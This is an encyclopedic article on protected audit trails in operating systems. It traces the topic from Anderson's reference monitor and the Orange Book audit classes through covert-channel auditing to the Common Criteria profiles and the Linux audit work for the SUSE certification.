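# Protected audit trails in operating systems, from the Orange Book to kernel audit subsystems

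## What an audit trail is and why the operating system must protect it

An audit trail is a stored sequence of records of security-relevant events on a computer, such as successful and failed logins, access to sensitive files and changes to users' permissions. A record usually gives the time, the kind of event, the user responsible and whether the attempt succeeded. Investigators use the trail to work out who did what, often weeks later and sometimes after an attacker has had full control of the machine, so its value as evidence depends on who could have changed it. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense required a protected audit trail for most of its ratings for secure operating systems, and makers of mainframes, Unix systems and desktop computers have built audit facilities into their products.

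### A program that keeps its own log

Suppose clerks connect to a payroll program on a shared computer. The program opens the salary file on their behalf and, after each lookup, appends the time, the clerk's name and the employee concerned to a log file. This log is accurate as long as the program runs the code its developers wrote. It is also more informative than anything the operating system could produce, because only the program keeps track of which clerk is asking and whose salary is being read.

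Now suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the program to make it run the attacker's own instructions. The program logs an access only when its code calls a logging routine, so the attacker can open the salary file and leave no record by skipping that routine. The attacker can also call the routine with an innocent clerk's name. If the program has permission to rewrite its log file, the attacker can change last week's entries too. All of this is possible because the system was designed to let the same program open the file and record the access.

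A separate logging service removes part of the problem. On many Linux systems, programs send their messages to the journal, a service in the systemd suite. The journal adds what the systemd manual calls "trusted fields", such as the process and user ID, which the sending program cannot alter. A subverted payroll program can therefore no longer pass itself off as the mail server, but it can still send a false message under its own identity, or send nothing. The trusted fields can also mislead, because when one process starts another and the second one's output reaches the journal over the first one's connection, the entry carries the first one's credentials.

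### The kernel, the reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, is a better place for the recorder because programs can do very little without it. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they can compute with their own memory but cannot directly reach the disk, the network or another program's data. To reach any of these, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel, which runs in an unrestricted mode, checks whether the caller has permission and then carries out the request or refuses it. Security writers call the active party in such a request the subject and the thing it acts on the object. When the payroll program opens the salary file, the running program is the subject and the file is the object.

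The idea that every such request should pass one trustworthy check comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted to put users with different security clearances on one computer and let them write programs there. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system could withstand a "malicious user", meaning someone with a legitimate account who programs the machine to get at other people's data. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every reference by a program to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list amounts to a table with subjects down the side, objects along the top and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

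- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases and that nothing gets round it.

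Anderson's worked example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But most of GCOS ran in supervisor state, where the hardware suspended this check, even when GCOS was doing a job for a user. GCOS could not be trusted as the checking mechanism itself, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was also open to tampering, as several teams had already penetrated it.

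Anderson's reference monitor concept assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that physical safeguards protect the machine and its disks, and that the hardware works. It concerns only permission and does not require a record of what the monitor allowed. But the monitor is the obvious place to record each access, because every access must pass through it. The panel treated this kind of monitoring as a separate research topic. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) identified the critical issue in that topic as how to protect the surveillance itself and stop anyone from bypassing it, and left the answer to future work.

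Commercial operating systems were mostly too large to meet the smallness requirement. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly called the Orange Book, therefore adopted a looser term, the trusted computing base (TCB). The TCB is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system's security policy to hold. Anything outside it can misbehave without breaking the protection. The term covers both systems with a small, purpose-built security kernel and systems whose checking mechanism is too large or complex to verify fully. On a general-purpose computer, the TCB may include the entire operating system. This is a concession because, as the Orange Book acknowledges, it is harder to be confident in a TCB that contains more code.

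### Moving the recorder into the kernel

If the recorder in the payroll example is in the kernel, then whenever any process opens the salary file, the kernel code that handles the request also writes an audit record with the process, user, file, time and outcome. An attacker who has taken over the payroll program can still skip its logging routine, but has to make the system call to read the salaries, and the kernel records that call no matter what code issued it. The kernel also stores the trail where the payroll program has no permission to write, so the attacker can't use the program to change or delete older records.

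In *A Model of Security Monitoring*, Bishop (1989) made the same comparison using a program that logs changes to files. If the monitor relies on a library to make log entries, an attacker can write a substitute library that sends the same request to the operating system without logging it. If the monitor is part of the kernel, the attacker has to replace the kernel, which Bishop called "a decidedly nontrivial task".

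The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), which explains the Orange Book's audit requirements to manufacturers and users, also puts the stored trail and the switch that turns event recording on and off under the TCB's protection. The switch needs protection because someone who can deselect "file opened" can keep those events out of the trail without tampering with the recorder or the stored records.

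Moving the record into the kernel loses some of its meaning. The kernel's record shows that the payroll program opened the salary file at 10:42, but not which clerk it was acting for or whose salary was looked up. If the program opens the file each morning and keeps it open, and the kernel records only openings, a single record covers all of the day's lookups, legitimate or not. A subverted program that uses a permission it legitimately holds leaves the same kernel record as a healthy one. The program's own log therefore remains useful alongside the kernel's trail, because an opening in the trail with no matching entry in the log is worth investigating.

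### Recording events and examining them

In everyday technical usage, "audit" covers both making records and reading them, but Bishop distinguished logging, which is making a record, from auditing, which is analysing it. In Bishop's illustration, a guard logs people as they enter and leave a secured building. At the end of the day, a clerk audits the log by crossing off everyone who has both entered and left, checking whether those still inside have permission to stay overnight, and calling the security office about anyone who does not. Bishop called these steps reduction, analysis and notification. Even a perfectly kept log is of no use to the building if no one reads it.

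The National Computer Security Center gave an audit mechanism five goals, and most of them depend on the clerk as much as on the guard:

1. To allow review of patterns of access to a given object, of the history of a given person or process, and of how well the system's protection mechanisms are working.
2. To allow discovery of repeated attempts, by users or outsiders, to get past those mechanisms.
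3. To allow discovery of any use of privilege by someone who takes on a more powerful role than their own, as when a programmer becomes an administrator. Such a person may not have bypassed anything, but the change of role makes a violation possible.
4. To deter people from habitually trying to bypass the protection.
5. To give users further assurance that attempts at bypass will come to light. Even when an attempt succeeds, the trail helps to establish the damage.

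Deterrence works only on people who know that the trail exists and that somebody uses it, so the guide counts ordinary users among the users of the audit mechanism. Damage assessment is technically the most demanding goal, because the trail must survive an attack that has already got past the system's other defences.

### Completeness

An audit trail is complete if it contains every event that its operators meant to record. Bishop worked with a stricter, mathematical notion, under which a reader can reconstruct the system's whole history from the log. Let σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the successive states of the part of the system that matters for security, and let the log be a sequence of entries o₀, o₁, o₂ and so on. Bishop proved that the log is complete exactly when it meets these conditions:

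- each entry is invertible, meaning that it corresponds to one possible event or state and no other;
- o₀ records the initial state σ₀;
- each later entry oᵢ records either the new state σᵢ or the action that turned σᵢ₋₁ into σᵢ.

The proof assumes that "the part of the system that matters" includes everything able to affect it, an assumption that is easy to break in practice. Suppose the trail records every system call that changes the permissions on the salary file. Those permissions are themselves data on the disk, and a user who is allowed to write directly to the disk can change them without making any of those calls. The trail would then have no entry for the change. The list of events should therefore include direct writes to the disk as well. Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its reference monitor rules out the same kind of bypass.

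The choice between recording states and recording actions depends mostly on overhead. Scanning a large part of the system every millisecond would make it unusable, but with occasional scans an attacker can change something, take what they want and undo the change before the next scan. Recording actions as they happen adds much less overhead and also shows how a change came about. However, Bishop observed that most action logs leave out the initial state or assume that it was secure. An attacker can also hide a change by altering one entry in an action log, whereas in a log of states they would have to alter every entry after the change.

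### Three kinds of adversary

How well an audit trail resists attack depends largely on who the attacker is. An ordinary user can run programs, but only with the permissions of one account. The subverted payroll program also belongs in this group as long as the attacker has only the program's own permissions. Against such an attacker, a correctly working kernel can make the trail tamper-resistant, meaning that the attacker cannot alter or delete stored records. The attacker can still open thousands of files for no purpose, producing thousands of accurate records that make the interesting one hard to find.

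An intruder with full privilege controls the TCB itself, often after starting as an ordinary user. Anderson described how this happened on one system of the time. The operating system offered a service that copied small amounts of data between a user's memory and its own, but it did not check the addresses properly. A user could supply an address inside the operating system, overwrite the code there and seize the machine. After that, the intruder can add to the operating system or replace parts of it, including the audit recorder. The kernel then loses its advantage over the payroll program's private log. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker controls what the machine writes.

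For entries written before the takeover, tamper resistance differs from tamper evidence. A tamper-evident trail lets a later check detect alteration or deletion but does not prevent either. Cryptography can make a trail tamper-evident if the compromised machine eventually communicates with a trusted one, but it cannot prevent deletion. For that, Schneier and Kelsey pointed to hardware that does not allow erasure, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The National Computer Security Center noted that such hardware does not protect records still waiting in the computer's memory. Sending records to a second, physically secure machine protects the copies that arrive, but an intruder on the first machine can still disable the software that produces them or make it send misleading ones. Disabling the software is easier to notice, because a long silence is a sign that something is wrong.

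A dishonest administrator does not need a flaw in the system. This person may have the same powers as the intruder but holds them legitimately, and the TCB cannot tell a proper command from a corrupt one. The National Computer Security Center's guide lists this case under "unavoidable security risks". An administrator could stop the auditing, corrupt files for personal gain and start it again. One with access to other people's login details could also sign in as a colleague, and the trail would then be complete and unaltered but would identify the wrong person. Better kernel code does not help much with either problem. The guide recommends checking the administrator's background and putting someone else in charge of the audit.

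## The Orange Book's audit requirements, class by class

The Orange Book rating a computer maker wanted determined whether it had to provide a protected audit trail and how much the trail had to cover. The book first appeared in August 1983, and a slightly revised version became a military standard in December 1985. The Department of Defense (1985) intended it to tell manufacturers which security features to build, give government buyers a measure of how far they could trust a product, and supply wording for purchasing specifications.

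### Divisions and classes

The Orange Book sorts systems into four divisions. Division D is for systems that failed to qualify for a higher division. Division C covers discretionary protection, in which users decide who else may read or change their files. Division B adds mandatory protection, in which the system attaches labels such as Secret to programs and data and enforces label-based rules that a file's owner cannot waive. Division A has the same features as the highest class in division B but requires mathematical evidence that the design is sound. Divisions C and B are split into classes, making seven classes in all, and each class adds to the requirements of the one below it.

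The Orange Book requires both features, which are what the system does, and assurance, which is evidence that the system does it correctly. An audit trail is a feature, and tests showing that ordinary users cannot erase it are assurance.

To obtain a rating, a manufacturer submitted a finished product to the National Computer Security Center, whose evaluators studied the design, tested a working copy and published a report. The rating did not authorise anyone to process classified data, because a separate official decided that for each installation. But ratings did affect procurement. Baker recounts in *Assessing Controlled Access Protection* that a federal policy of July 1987 gave agencies five years to bring shared computers up to class C2 if their users had different authorisations to the classified or sensitive data on them. The Department of Defense set its own deadline of 1992.

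The Department of Defense's *Requirement Directory*, an appendix to the Orange Book, traces each requirement through the classes. Audit starts at C2 and grows in three further steps:

| Class | Title | What the class adds to audit |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | No requirement |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | No requirement |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | A protected trail, with a list of events and fields, and selection by user |
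| B1 | Labeled security protection | The object's security level in the record, selection by that level, and overrides of the markings on printed output |
| B2 | Structured protection | Events that programs could use for covert storage channels |
| B3 | Security domains | A monitor that alerts the security administrator at a threshold and then acts to end the event |
| A1 | Verified design | Nothing |

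Class C1 is for cooperating users who work with data of the same sensitivity. It requires them to log in, but only C2 and higher classes require the system to be able to identify each individual uniquely. An audit trail on a C1 system might therefore not show who was responsible for an action.

### What a C2 system must be able to record

At C2, the TCB must be able to record these events:

- use of the login mechanism;
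- the introduction of an object into a user's address space (the memory that the user's programs can reach), as when a program opens a file or starts another program;
- deletion of objects;
- actions of computer operators, system administrators and security officers;
- other security-relevant events.

Every record must give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Login records must also give the origin of the request, and records of opening or deleting an object must name the object. The two records below, with invented values, contain everything the C2 text demands:

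| Field | Failed login | Opened file |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 March 1988, 10:39:51 | 14 March 1988, 10:42:07 |
| User | rortiz | rortiz |
| Type of event | Login | File open |
| Outcome | Failure | Success |
| Origin | Terminal 17 | Not required |
| Object | Not required | /payroll/salaries |

These fields show that someone using the account rortiz opened the salary file, but not which program or terminal they used. An investigator can look for the terminal in the record of the latest successful login, but if rortiz was logged in at two terminals, the required fields do not identify which one was used.

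People sometimes type their password where the system expects their name, and recording the user field of the failed login exactly as typed would put the password in the audit trail. The National Computer Security Center therefore recommended leaving out any name the system did not recognise. It made an exception for terminals with a formatted login screen, where this mistake is less likely and the attempted name may help to identify an intruder.

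The wording left makers some room for interpretation. The Orange Book's C2 text refers to "deletion of objects", which most readers would take to mean destroying a file. The corresponding item in the Center's audit guide is deletion from a user's address space, and Baker's examples of it include closing a file and ending a program. The guide's C2 requirements also include auditing the production of printed output and describing any change an administrator makes to the security databases. Neither requirement appears in the C2 text, and according to the guide itself, evaluators may judge a system only by the Orange Book.

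The most important phrase in the requirement is "shall be able to". Baker stresses that a C2 system must be capable of auditing but need not do any. The official who approves an installation decides which events it must record, and a security officer configures the system to record them. The Center's guide advises against recording nothing but allows it, because its purpose was to provide the capability without forcing it on users who did not want it. A C2 rating is therefore evidence of a product's auditing capability but not of what any particular site recorded.

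A C2 system must also let the administrator audit selected users. Baker accepts either a design that filters events before recording them or one that extracts them from the trail afterwards.

### The three protection rules

The C2 text requires the TCB to protect the trail from modification, destruction and unauthorised reading. It does not mention the control that turns recording on and off. The National Computer Security Center spelled out the protection in three rules:

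1. The mechanism that records events is part of the TCB, which protects it from unauthorised modification or circumvention.
2. The TCB protects the trail itself. Only audit personnel may have access to it, and nobody may modify it without authorisation.
3. The mechanism that enables and disables the recording of events is part of the TCB, out of reach of unauthorised users.

If any one of these rules fails, an attacker can falsify the trail or keep events out of it. The ban on unauthorised reading instead protects secrets. Under the guide, the trail is at least as sensitive as the most sensitive data on the system, so a tape of audit records from a Top Secret machine needs the same physical protection as a Top Secret tape.

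The third rule must also hold through a breakdown. If the power fails after the administrator has selected certain events, the guide calls for a check that the same selection is in force after recovery. It also recommends that the security administrator be unable to exclude their own actions from the trail. The three rules restrict only unauthorised people, so the guide advises appointing a separate auditor. Baker adds that the TCB must protect the trail from loss through overwriting, a system crash or exhausted storage, and the guide lists several responses to a full disk.

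### Labels at B1

Mandatory protection begins at B1. Each label combines a level L, such as Secret, with a set of categories K, such as project names. A program s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o) and K(s) contains every category in K(o). It may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o) and K(o) contains every category in K(s). The write rule prevents a program that holds Top Secret data from copying it into a Secret file, even if the person running the program owns both files.

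At B1, audit records must include the security level of any object a user opens or deletes, and the administrator must be able to select events by that level. An investigator can then search for every access to Top Secret files without first listing those files. The Center's guide also recommends recording the program's security level, which the Orange Book does not require.

Several other B1 audit requirements concern data entering or leaving the system. B1 systems print a sensitivity marking at the top and bottom of each page by default, and the TCB must be able to audit any override of these markings. The system's access checks cannot protect a printed page, so whoever holds it relies on the marking to know how to handle it. The TCB must also be able to audit the import of unlabelled data and any change to the level of a communication channel or device.

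### Covert storage channels at B2

The B1 rules govern reading and writing, but two programs can communicate without reading or writing a shared file. A covert channel is any path that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. In a covert storage channel, one process changes something stored in the system and another detects the change. In a covert timing channel, one process alters how quickly the system responds to another.

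*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) analysed an example from Secure Xenix, a Unix-type system. Unix keeps information about each file in use in a table of limited size, the inode table. A program with a hidden purpose that has read Top Secret data can use this table to pass the data to an accomplice program running at a lower security level, using only operations that the access rules permit. To send a 1, it opens files until the table is full, so the accomplice gets an error when it tries to open a file. To send a 0, it closes a file, so the accomplice's attempt succeeds.

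The capacity of such a channel depends on how long the operations take. A simple estimate, which assumes that no other programs interfere and that zeros and ones are equally common, is:

B = 1 / (T_r + T_s + 2T_cs)

Here T_r is the average time the receiver needs to read a bit and prepare for the next, T_s is the average time the sender needs to set one, and T_cs is the time the processor takes to switch between programs. On an IBM PS/2 these were 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds, which gives about 47 bits per second. In a second Secure Xenix channel, the sender either puts a file in a directory or leaves the directory empty, and the receiver finds out which by trying to delete the directory. This channel had a capacity of only about half a bit per second.

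From B2 upwards, the TCB must be able to audit the events that programs could use to exploit known covert storage channels. The developer must search for such channels, estimate the capacity of each, and state the capacity of any whose use the audit mechanism cannot detect. According to the Orange Book's guideline on covert channels, the Department of Defense did not simply demand their removal, because slowing a channel down often slows legitimate users too. Auditing gives administrators a way to detect significant leaks and, in the department's view, does not hurt performance.

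The same guideline classed capacities above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It described channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that a TCB be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The Center's 1987 guide repeats that recommendation and adds that the TCB "shall audit" a covert storage channel above ten bits per second. The guide attributes this requirement to the Orange Book, but the Orange Book's guideline on covert channels does not contain the ten-bit figure. By these thresholds, the TCB must audit the inode channel, but auditing the directory channel is only advisable.

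Gligor questioned whether fixed thresholds make sense, since the harm from a leak depends on what leaks. In one example, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would need more than an hour to leak 0.2 per cent of them, and an auditor would probably notice its use in that time. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. At the Orange Book's lowest threshold, one bit in ten seconds, a whole key leaks in under eleven minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, one-fiftieth of the threshold.

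Auditing covert channels is also harder than the requirement implies. In the inode example, a failure to open a file because the table is full points to a possible receiver. But a successful open may come from the sender filling the table, the receiver reading a 0, or an innocent program that needs a file. The usual record formats had no field for the shared item that an operation changed or revealed, in this case the state of the table. Even with such a field, a user could disguise a transmission by spreading it across several channels. The trail also doesn't show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Gligor pointed to published solutions for some of these problems on Secure Xenix but considered auditing impractical for certain timing channels. Gligor also noted that audit is a weaker deterrent when the system only has to be capable of it, as at C2.

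### The alarm at B3

Below class B3, an administrator may not learn of an attack until they read the audit trail, which the Center's guide recommends doing at least once a week. A B3 system must have a mechanism to monitor individual or accumulated events that may indicate an imminent violation of the security policy. When these events exceed a threshold, the mechanism must immediately notify the security administrator. If they continue, the system must take the "least disruptive action" to end them.

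The guide's main example is repeated failed logins. Suppose, for illustration, that a site sets the threshold at five failures from one terminal, since the Orange Book doesn't specify a number. On the sixth failure, the system alerts the administrator, and if the attempts continue, it locks the terminal. Other possible responses include ending the suspect's processes. Under the guide, makers need not prove that their chosen response is the least disruptive available. Any action that ends the event is acceptable, but halting the whole system should be a last resort. The guide also lists the use of covert timing channels that may exceed ten bits per second as a reason for an alarm, although such use is among the hardest events to recognise.

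The B3 alarm adds code to the TCB, because the Orange Book places the monitoring mechanism inside it. This makes it harder to meet another B3 requirement, that the TCB be small enough for thorough analysis and exclude modules that are not critical to protection. The guide limits the added code by allowing the tools that summarise the trail for later reading to stay outside the TCB.

### Why A1 adds no audit features

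A1 systems are functionally equivalent to B3 systems, so their audit trails need not contain anything more. A1 adds evidence that the system works as designed. The maker must write a formal specification of the TCB, show that it agrees with a mathematical model of the security policy, and trace the code back to the specification. The maker must also use formal methods in the search for covert channels and protect the master copies of the software from tampering.

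The Department of Defense justified this emphasis by pointing to the limits of testing. When a vendor adds security to an existing system, the TCB tends to spread over most of the system, and testing becomes the only practical way to evaluate it. Tests can't cover every case in something so complex, so a later attack may still succeed. A system with a simple, separate TCB can be analyzed as well as tested, which gives stronger grounds for confidence when the data is more sensitive or the users are less uniformly cleared. A B3 audit trail and an A1 audit trail may therefore contain identical records, but the A1 system offers better evidence that nobody can bypass the recorder.

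Testing also became more demanding. In division C, evaluators had to devise at least five attacks of their own and spend at least twenty hours at the machine. In division A, they had to devise at least twenty-five, and each team member had to spend at least fifty hours at the machine. C2 testing had to include a search for obvious flaws that would give unauthorised access to audit data. A product could pass at B3 only if the evaluators found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable errors in the code.

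The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that at C2 and B1 the audit trail may be the main means of detecting a break-in, because the other defences are weaker, but that "the audit resources are more susceptible to penetration and corruption", because the same TCB protects them. The guide nevertheless allows makers to deal with a known flaw in these classes by recording every use of the mechanism that contains it. That may work if the flaw exposes only ordinary files, but an attacker who uses it to gain control of the TCB can also interfere with the record. From B2 upwards, makers must correct every flaw that testing finds or accept a lower rating.

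### The 1985 revision and the evaluation of Multics

An unsigned summary of the differences between the two editions, *DoD Standard 5200.28*, shows that the audit requirement changed in only a few places. From C2 upwards, the revision added "other security relevant events" to the list of events the TCB must be able to record. The 1983 list was closed, so a maker could satisfy it without recording, for example, a user's change to a file's permissions. A new glossary entry defined the phrase as any attempt to change the security state of the system, such as by changing a password or access permissions, or to violate the system's policy.

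The revision also introduced the "least disruptive action" at B3 and A1, where the 1983 text had required the alarm only to notify the administrator. In the design documents required from B2 upwards, makers now had to explain why their access-checking mechanism was "tamper resistant"; the 1983 text had said "tamperproof". The 1985 summary of class B3 still calls for a tamperproof TCB.

Some products were rated under the older wording. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986) gave a B2 rating to Multics, a time-sharing system. The evaluation began in December 1982, before the first edition was published, and used the 1983 text even though the report appeared six months after the revision. It therefore did not test Multics against the broader list of events.

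Multics had an advantage over systems with security added later. Its processors enforced protection rings (nested levels of privilege), and most of the TCB's functions ran in the two innermost rings. An earlier version had enforced the rings in software, and the evaluators attributed all the weaknesses found in a 1974 penetration study to the software enforcement. The standard release of MR11.0 still did not fully qualify for B2 because security testing found minor inconsistencies. The rating covered only systems that had Honeywell's "security critical fixes" installed, ran on the hardware listed in the report, and used the most secure configuration described in the manual.

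## The Common Criteria audit requirements and operating system profiles

Under the Orange Book, a manufacturer that wanted a stronger audit trail had to aim for a higher class and meet all of that class's other requirements. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, has a catalogue of separate requirements instead of fixed classes. A protection profile is a set of requirements that a government agency, standards body or manufacturer selects from the catalogue for one kind of product. An earlier document, *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* (1992), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency, devoted its first volume to developing such profiles.

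### How the catalogue works

The catalogue has four levels: classes, families, components and elements. In the label FAU_STG.2.1, FAU is the security audit class, STG is its storage family, 2 is a component of that family and 1 is an element, a one-sentence requirement. A profile that uses a component must include all of its elements. Many components also depend on others. For example, FAU_GEN.1, which covers generating records, depends on a component for reliable time stamps.

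Many elements contain blanks. The profile's author fills in some and leaves others to the security target, a document in which a manufacturer states what a particular product does. Customers can read it to find out exactly what the evaluators examined. The Common Criteria's counterpart to the TCB is the TSF, the part of the product that enforces its security policy. Operating system evaluations often leave hardware out of the TSF, although the Orange Book's TCB included it.

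The catalogue also separates features from assurance, which the Orange Book had tied together in each class. Assurance has its own scale, from EAL1 to EAL7. In a certificate marked "CAPP/EAL3", CAPP identifies the set of features and EAL3 indicates how thoroughly the evaluators checked them.

### The six audit families

FAU_GEN.1 requires a product to be able to record a list of events, with the date and time, type of event, subject and outcome of each. Most of the list comes from the rest of the profile. Each component in the catalogue comes with its own suggested audit events, graded minimal, basic or detailed, and the profile's author chooses a grade. Three events concerning the audit system itself show the effect:

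- changing which events the system records is a minimal event;
- reading the audit trail is a basic event;
- the search terms someone used when reading the trail are a detailed event.

A profile set at the basic level includes the events marked minimal and basic and omits those marked detailed. A profile author can instead choose "not specified" and list the events individually. FAU_GEN.2 also requires the product to be able to associate each event caused by an identified user with that user.

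The selection family, FAU_SEL, lets an administrator choose which events to record, for example by user, object or event type. The review family, FAU_SAR, requires that authorised people can read and interpret the records, that nobody else can read them, and that there is a way to search or sort them.

The analysis family, FAU_SAA, has no counterpart at C2. Its simplest component applies fixed rules, such as a threshold for accumulated events. Another keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour and a "suspicion rating" that reflects how far current activity departs from it. The remaining two look for known signs of attack, one in single events and the other in sequences of events that may involve several people. The response family, FAU_ARP, requires the product to act when the analysis indicates a possible violation. Together, fixed-rule analysis and automatic response do much the same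 job as the alarm the Orange Book requires at B3.

The sixth family, FAU_STG, covers storage. Version 2.1 of the Common Criteria already had the same six families, but the 2022 edition inserted a new component at the start of this one and moved the others down:

| Earlier number | 2022 number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | FAU_STG.1 | Where the records go: the system itself, another machine over a protected channel, or elsewhere |
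| FAU_STG.1 | FAU_STG.2 | Protection of stored records from unauthorised deletion and modification |
| FAU_STG.2 | FAU_STG.3 | How much of the trail survives full storage, failure or attack |
| FAU_STG.3 | FAU_STG.4 | Action when the trail exceeds a set limit |
| FAU_STG.4 | FAU_STG.5 | Action when storage is full |

Under earlier editions, a claim of "FAU_STG.1" means that the product protects its stored audit trail, while under the 2022 edition it means only that the product can send records to a specified place. Both numberings will remain in use for some time. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by the security testing company atsec, new evaluations under the 2022 edition may use profiles written for the previous one until the end of 2027.

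Unlike the C2 text, the protection component allows a product either to prevent unauthorised modification of the stored records or only to detect it. A tamper-evident trail can therefore satisfy the 2022 FAU_STG.2 if it is also protected from deletion.

### One C2 sentence in two later profiles

Later profiles kept some parts of the C2 sentence that requires a protected audit trail and dropped others. NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999) restated C2 in Common Criteria terms and superseded it for evaluations. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluation in the United States, produces the current US profiles. NIAP rewrote version 5.0 of its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2025) for the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. The table compares the C2 sentence with the corresponding text in CAPP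 and version 5.0.

| Part of the C2 sentence | CAPP (1999) | NIAP profile, version 5.0 text |
|---|---|---|
| Create a trail of accesses to objects | Every request to operate on a protected object (FAU_GEN.1) | Successful and failed attempts to access data (FAU_GEN.1); a fuller list of file events is optional |
| Maintain it | An alarm at a set limit and the ability to block audited actions when the trail is full (FAU_STG.3 and FAU_STG.4) | No audit-class requirement |
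| Guard it against modification and destruction | FAU_STG.1 | No audit-class requirement; general access controls apply |
| Guard it against unauthorised access | FAU_SAR.2 | No audit-class requirement; general access controls apply |

CAPP kept every part of the C2 sentence on audit trails and went further in places. It covers all requests to operate on objects, whereas C2 specifically listed opening and deleting them. For auditing selected users, CAPP requires the system both to filter events before recording them and to extract records afterwards, where Baker had accepted either. CAPP also requires the system to be able to record changes to the audit settings and the clock, and every reading of the trail.

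NSA also made two concessions on storage in CAPP. An earlier draft had included the component that guarantees how much of the trail will survive a failure, but after outside review NSA replaced it with a weaker one that only protects stored records. Developers still had to document how many records waiting in memory a crash was likely to destroy, and show that they had minimised the loss. The Common Criteria text would also have obliged the system to respond in a fixed way when the trail was full. NSA added the words "be able to" so that the response could be a configurable option, and an administrator may therefore set a CAPP-compliant system to carry on without recording.

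The NIAP profile dropped much more. Its only component from the audit class is FAU_GEN.1, so it no longer includes that class's requirements to select events, provide tools for reading them or deal with full storage. An intermediate U.S. Government profile for "basic robustness" environments had kept the components for event selection and storage. The NIAP profile still gives the trail some protection through a general access-control component, FPT_ACF_EXT.1, which stops unprivileged users from changing or reading audit logs and certain other system files. It also keeps the link to the user, in a note explaining that the "subject" in a record is the user on whose behalf the process acts.

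Version 5.0 requires the system to be able to record logins, uses of special privileges, attempts to gain more privilege and attempts to access data. Recording who reads the audit trail, which CAPP required, is now one of several options. Other options include recording the loading of kernel modules and recording the creation, deletion and modification of files as separate events. The profile requires "exact conformance", so a manufacturer cannot add audit requirements to the evaluation beyond those the profile offers.

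The 5.0 text still has passages marked "TBD". Its predecessor, version 4.3 of NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022), also has only one heading from the audit class, audit data generation. The entry in sec-certs' database of certification documents, *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3*, lists that version as active, with an assurance level of EAL1, compared with EAL3 for CAPP. However, NIAP supplements the level with specific tests. For audit, evaluators must trigger each event the manufacturer claims to record and check the resulting record against the documented format.

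The requirements may have thinned partly because their purpose changed. CAPP's stated policy was to hold users accountable for their actions. In the profile that preceded version 5.0, NIAP described accountability as helping administrators discover unintentional problems with the system and their causes. It also said that sending event information immediately to another machine can help in responding to a break-in. Even in version 5.0, though, a protected connection to an audit server is only one of the options a manufacturer may select.

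The two profiles also assume different attackers. CAPP is for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protects against casual or inadvertent attempts to breach security. The NIAP profile assumes attackers on the network and compromised applications on the machine, such as the subverted payroll program. Both assume that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, so a certificate under either profile is not evidence that a system protects against the dishonest administrator.

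### The evaluation of SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 8

Linux had no audit system that met CAPP when IBM decided to sponsor its certification. From July 2002, the US government required a Common Criteria evaluation for products that process security-critical data, and Linux's commercial competitors already had certificates. *Achieving CAPP/EAL3+ Security Certification for Linux* (Shankar, Kirch and Ratliff, 2004) describes how IBM and the Linux distributor SUSE sought a certificate for SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 8. The testing company atsec did the evaluation under BSI, Germany's information security agency.

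The product received its first certificate, at EAL2+, in July 2003 without any new features. An updated version received CAPP certification at EAL3+ in January 2004. Shankar and colleagues put the time needed at "a few months", although people generally believed that certification could take years. They do not say how long the audit code alone took.

Much of what CAPP required was already there. The kernel cleared memory before giving it to another user, the file system supported detailed access lists, and SUSE's procedures for tracking changes to its code exceeded the requirement. Audit was the main gap. The team filled it with the Linux Audit System, or LAuS, which had three parts:

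- a kernel module that intercepted system calls and produced records;
- a background program, auditd, that loaded the administrator's filters into the kernel and wrote the resulting records to disk;
- command-line tools for displaying and searching the trail.

The kernel module proved far more complex than the team had expected. SUSE's kernel already carried more than 1,500 patches on top of the standard version, so the team wanted to change as little of it as possible. They attached LAuS where the kernel pauses a program for a debugger at the start and end of a system call. The kernel already checked there whether a debugger was following the process. The team extended that check to cover a second mark for audited processes, so processes without the mark ran no slower than before.

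CAPP also required each record to identify the user. The ordinary Linux user ID was not enough, because some programs change it while they run, and reconstructing the original from a chain of changes was impractical on servers where processes run for hundreds of days. The team therefore gave each process a login user ID, which the login software sets once. This ID stays the same when the process switches accounts, and child processes inherit it.

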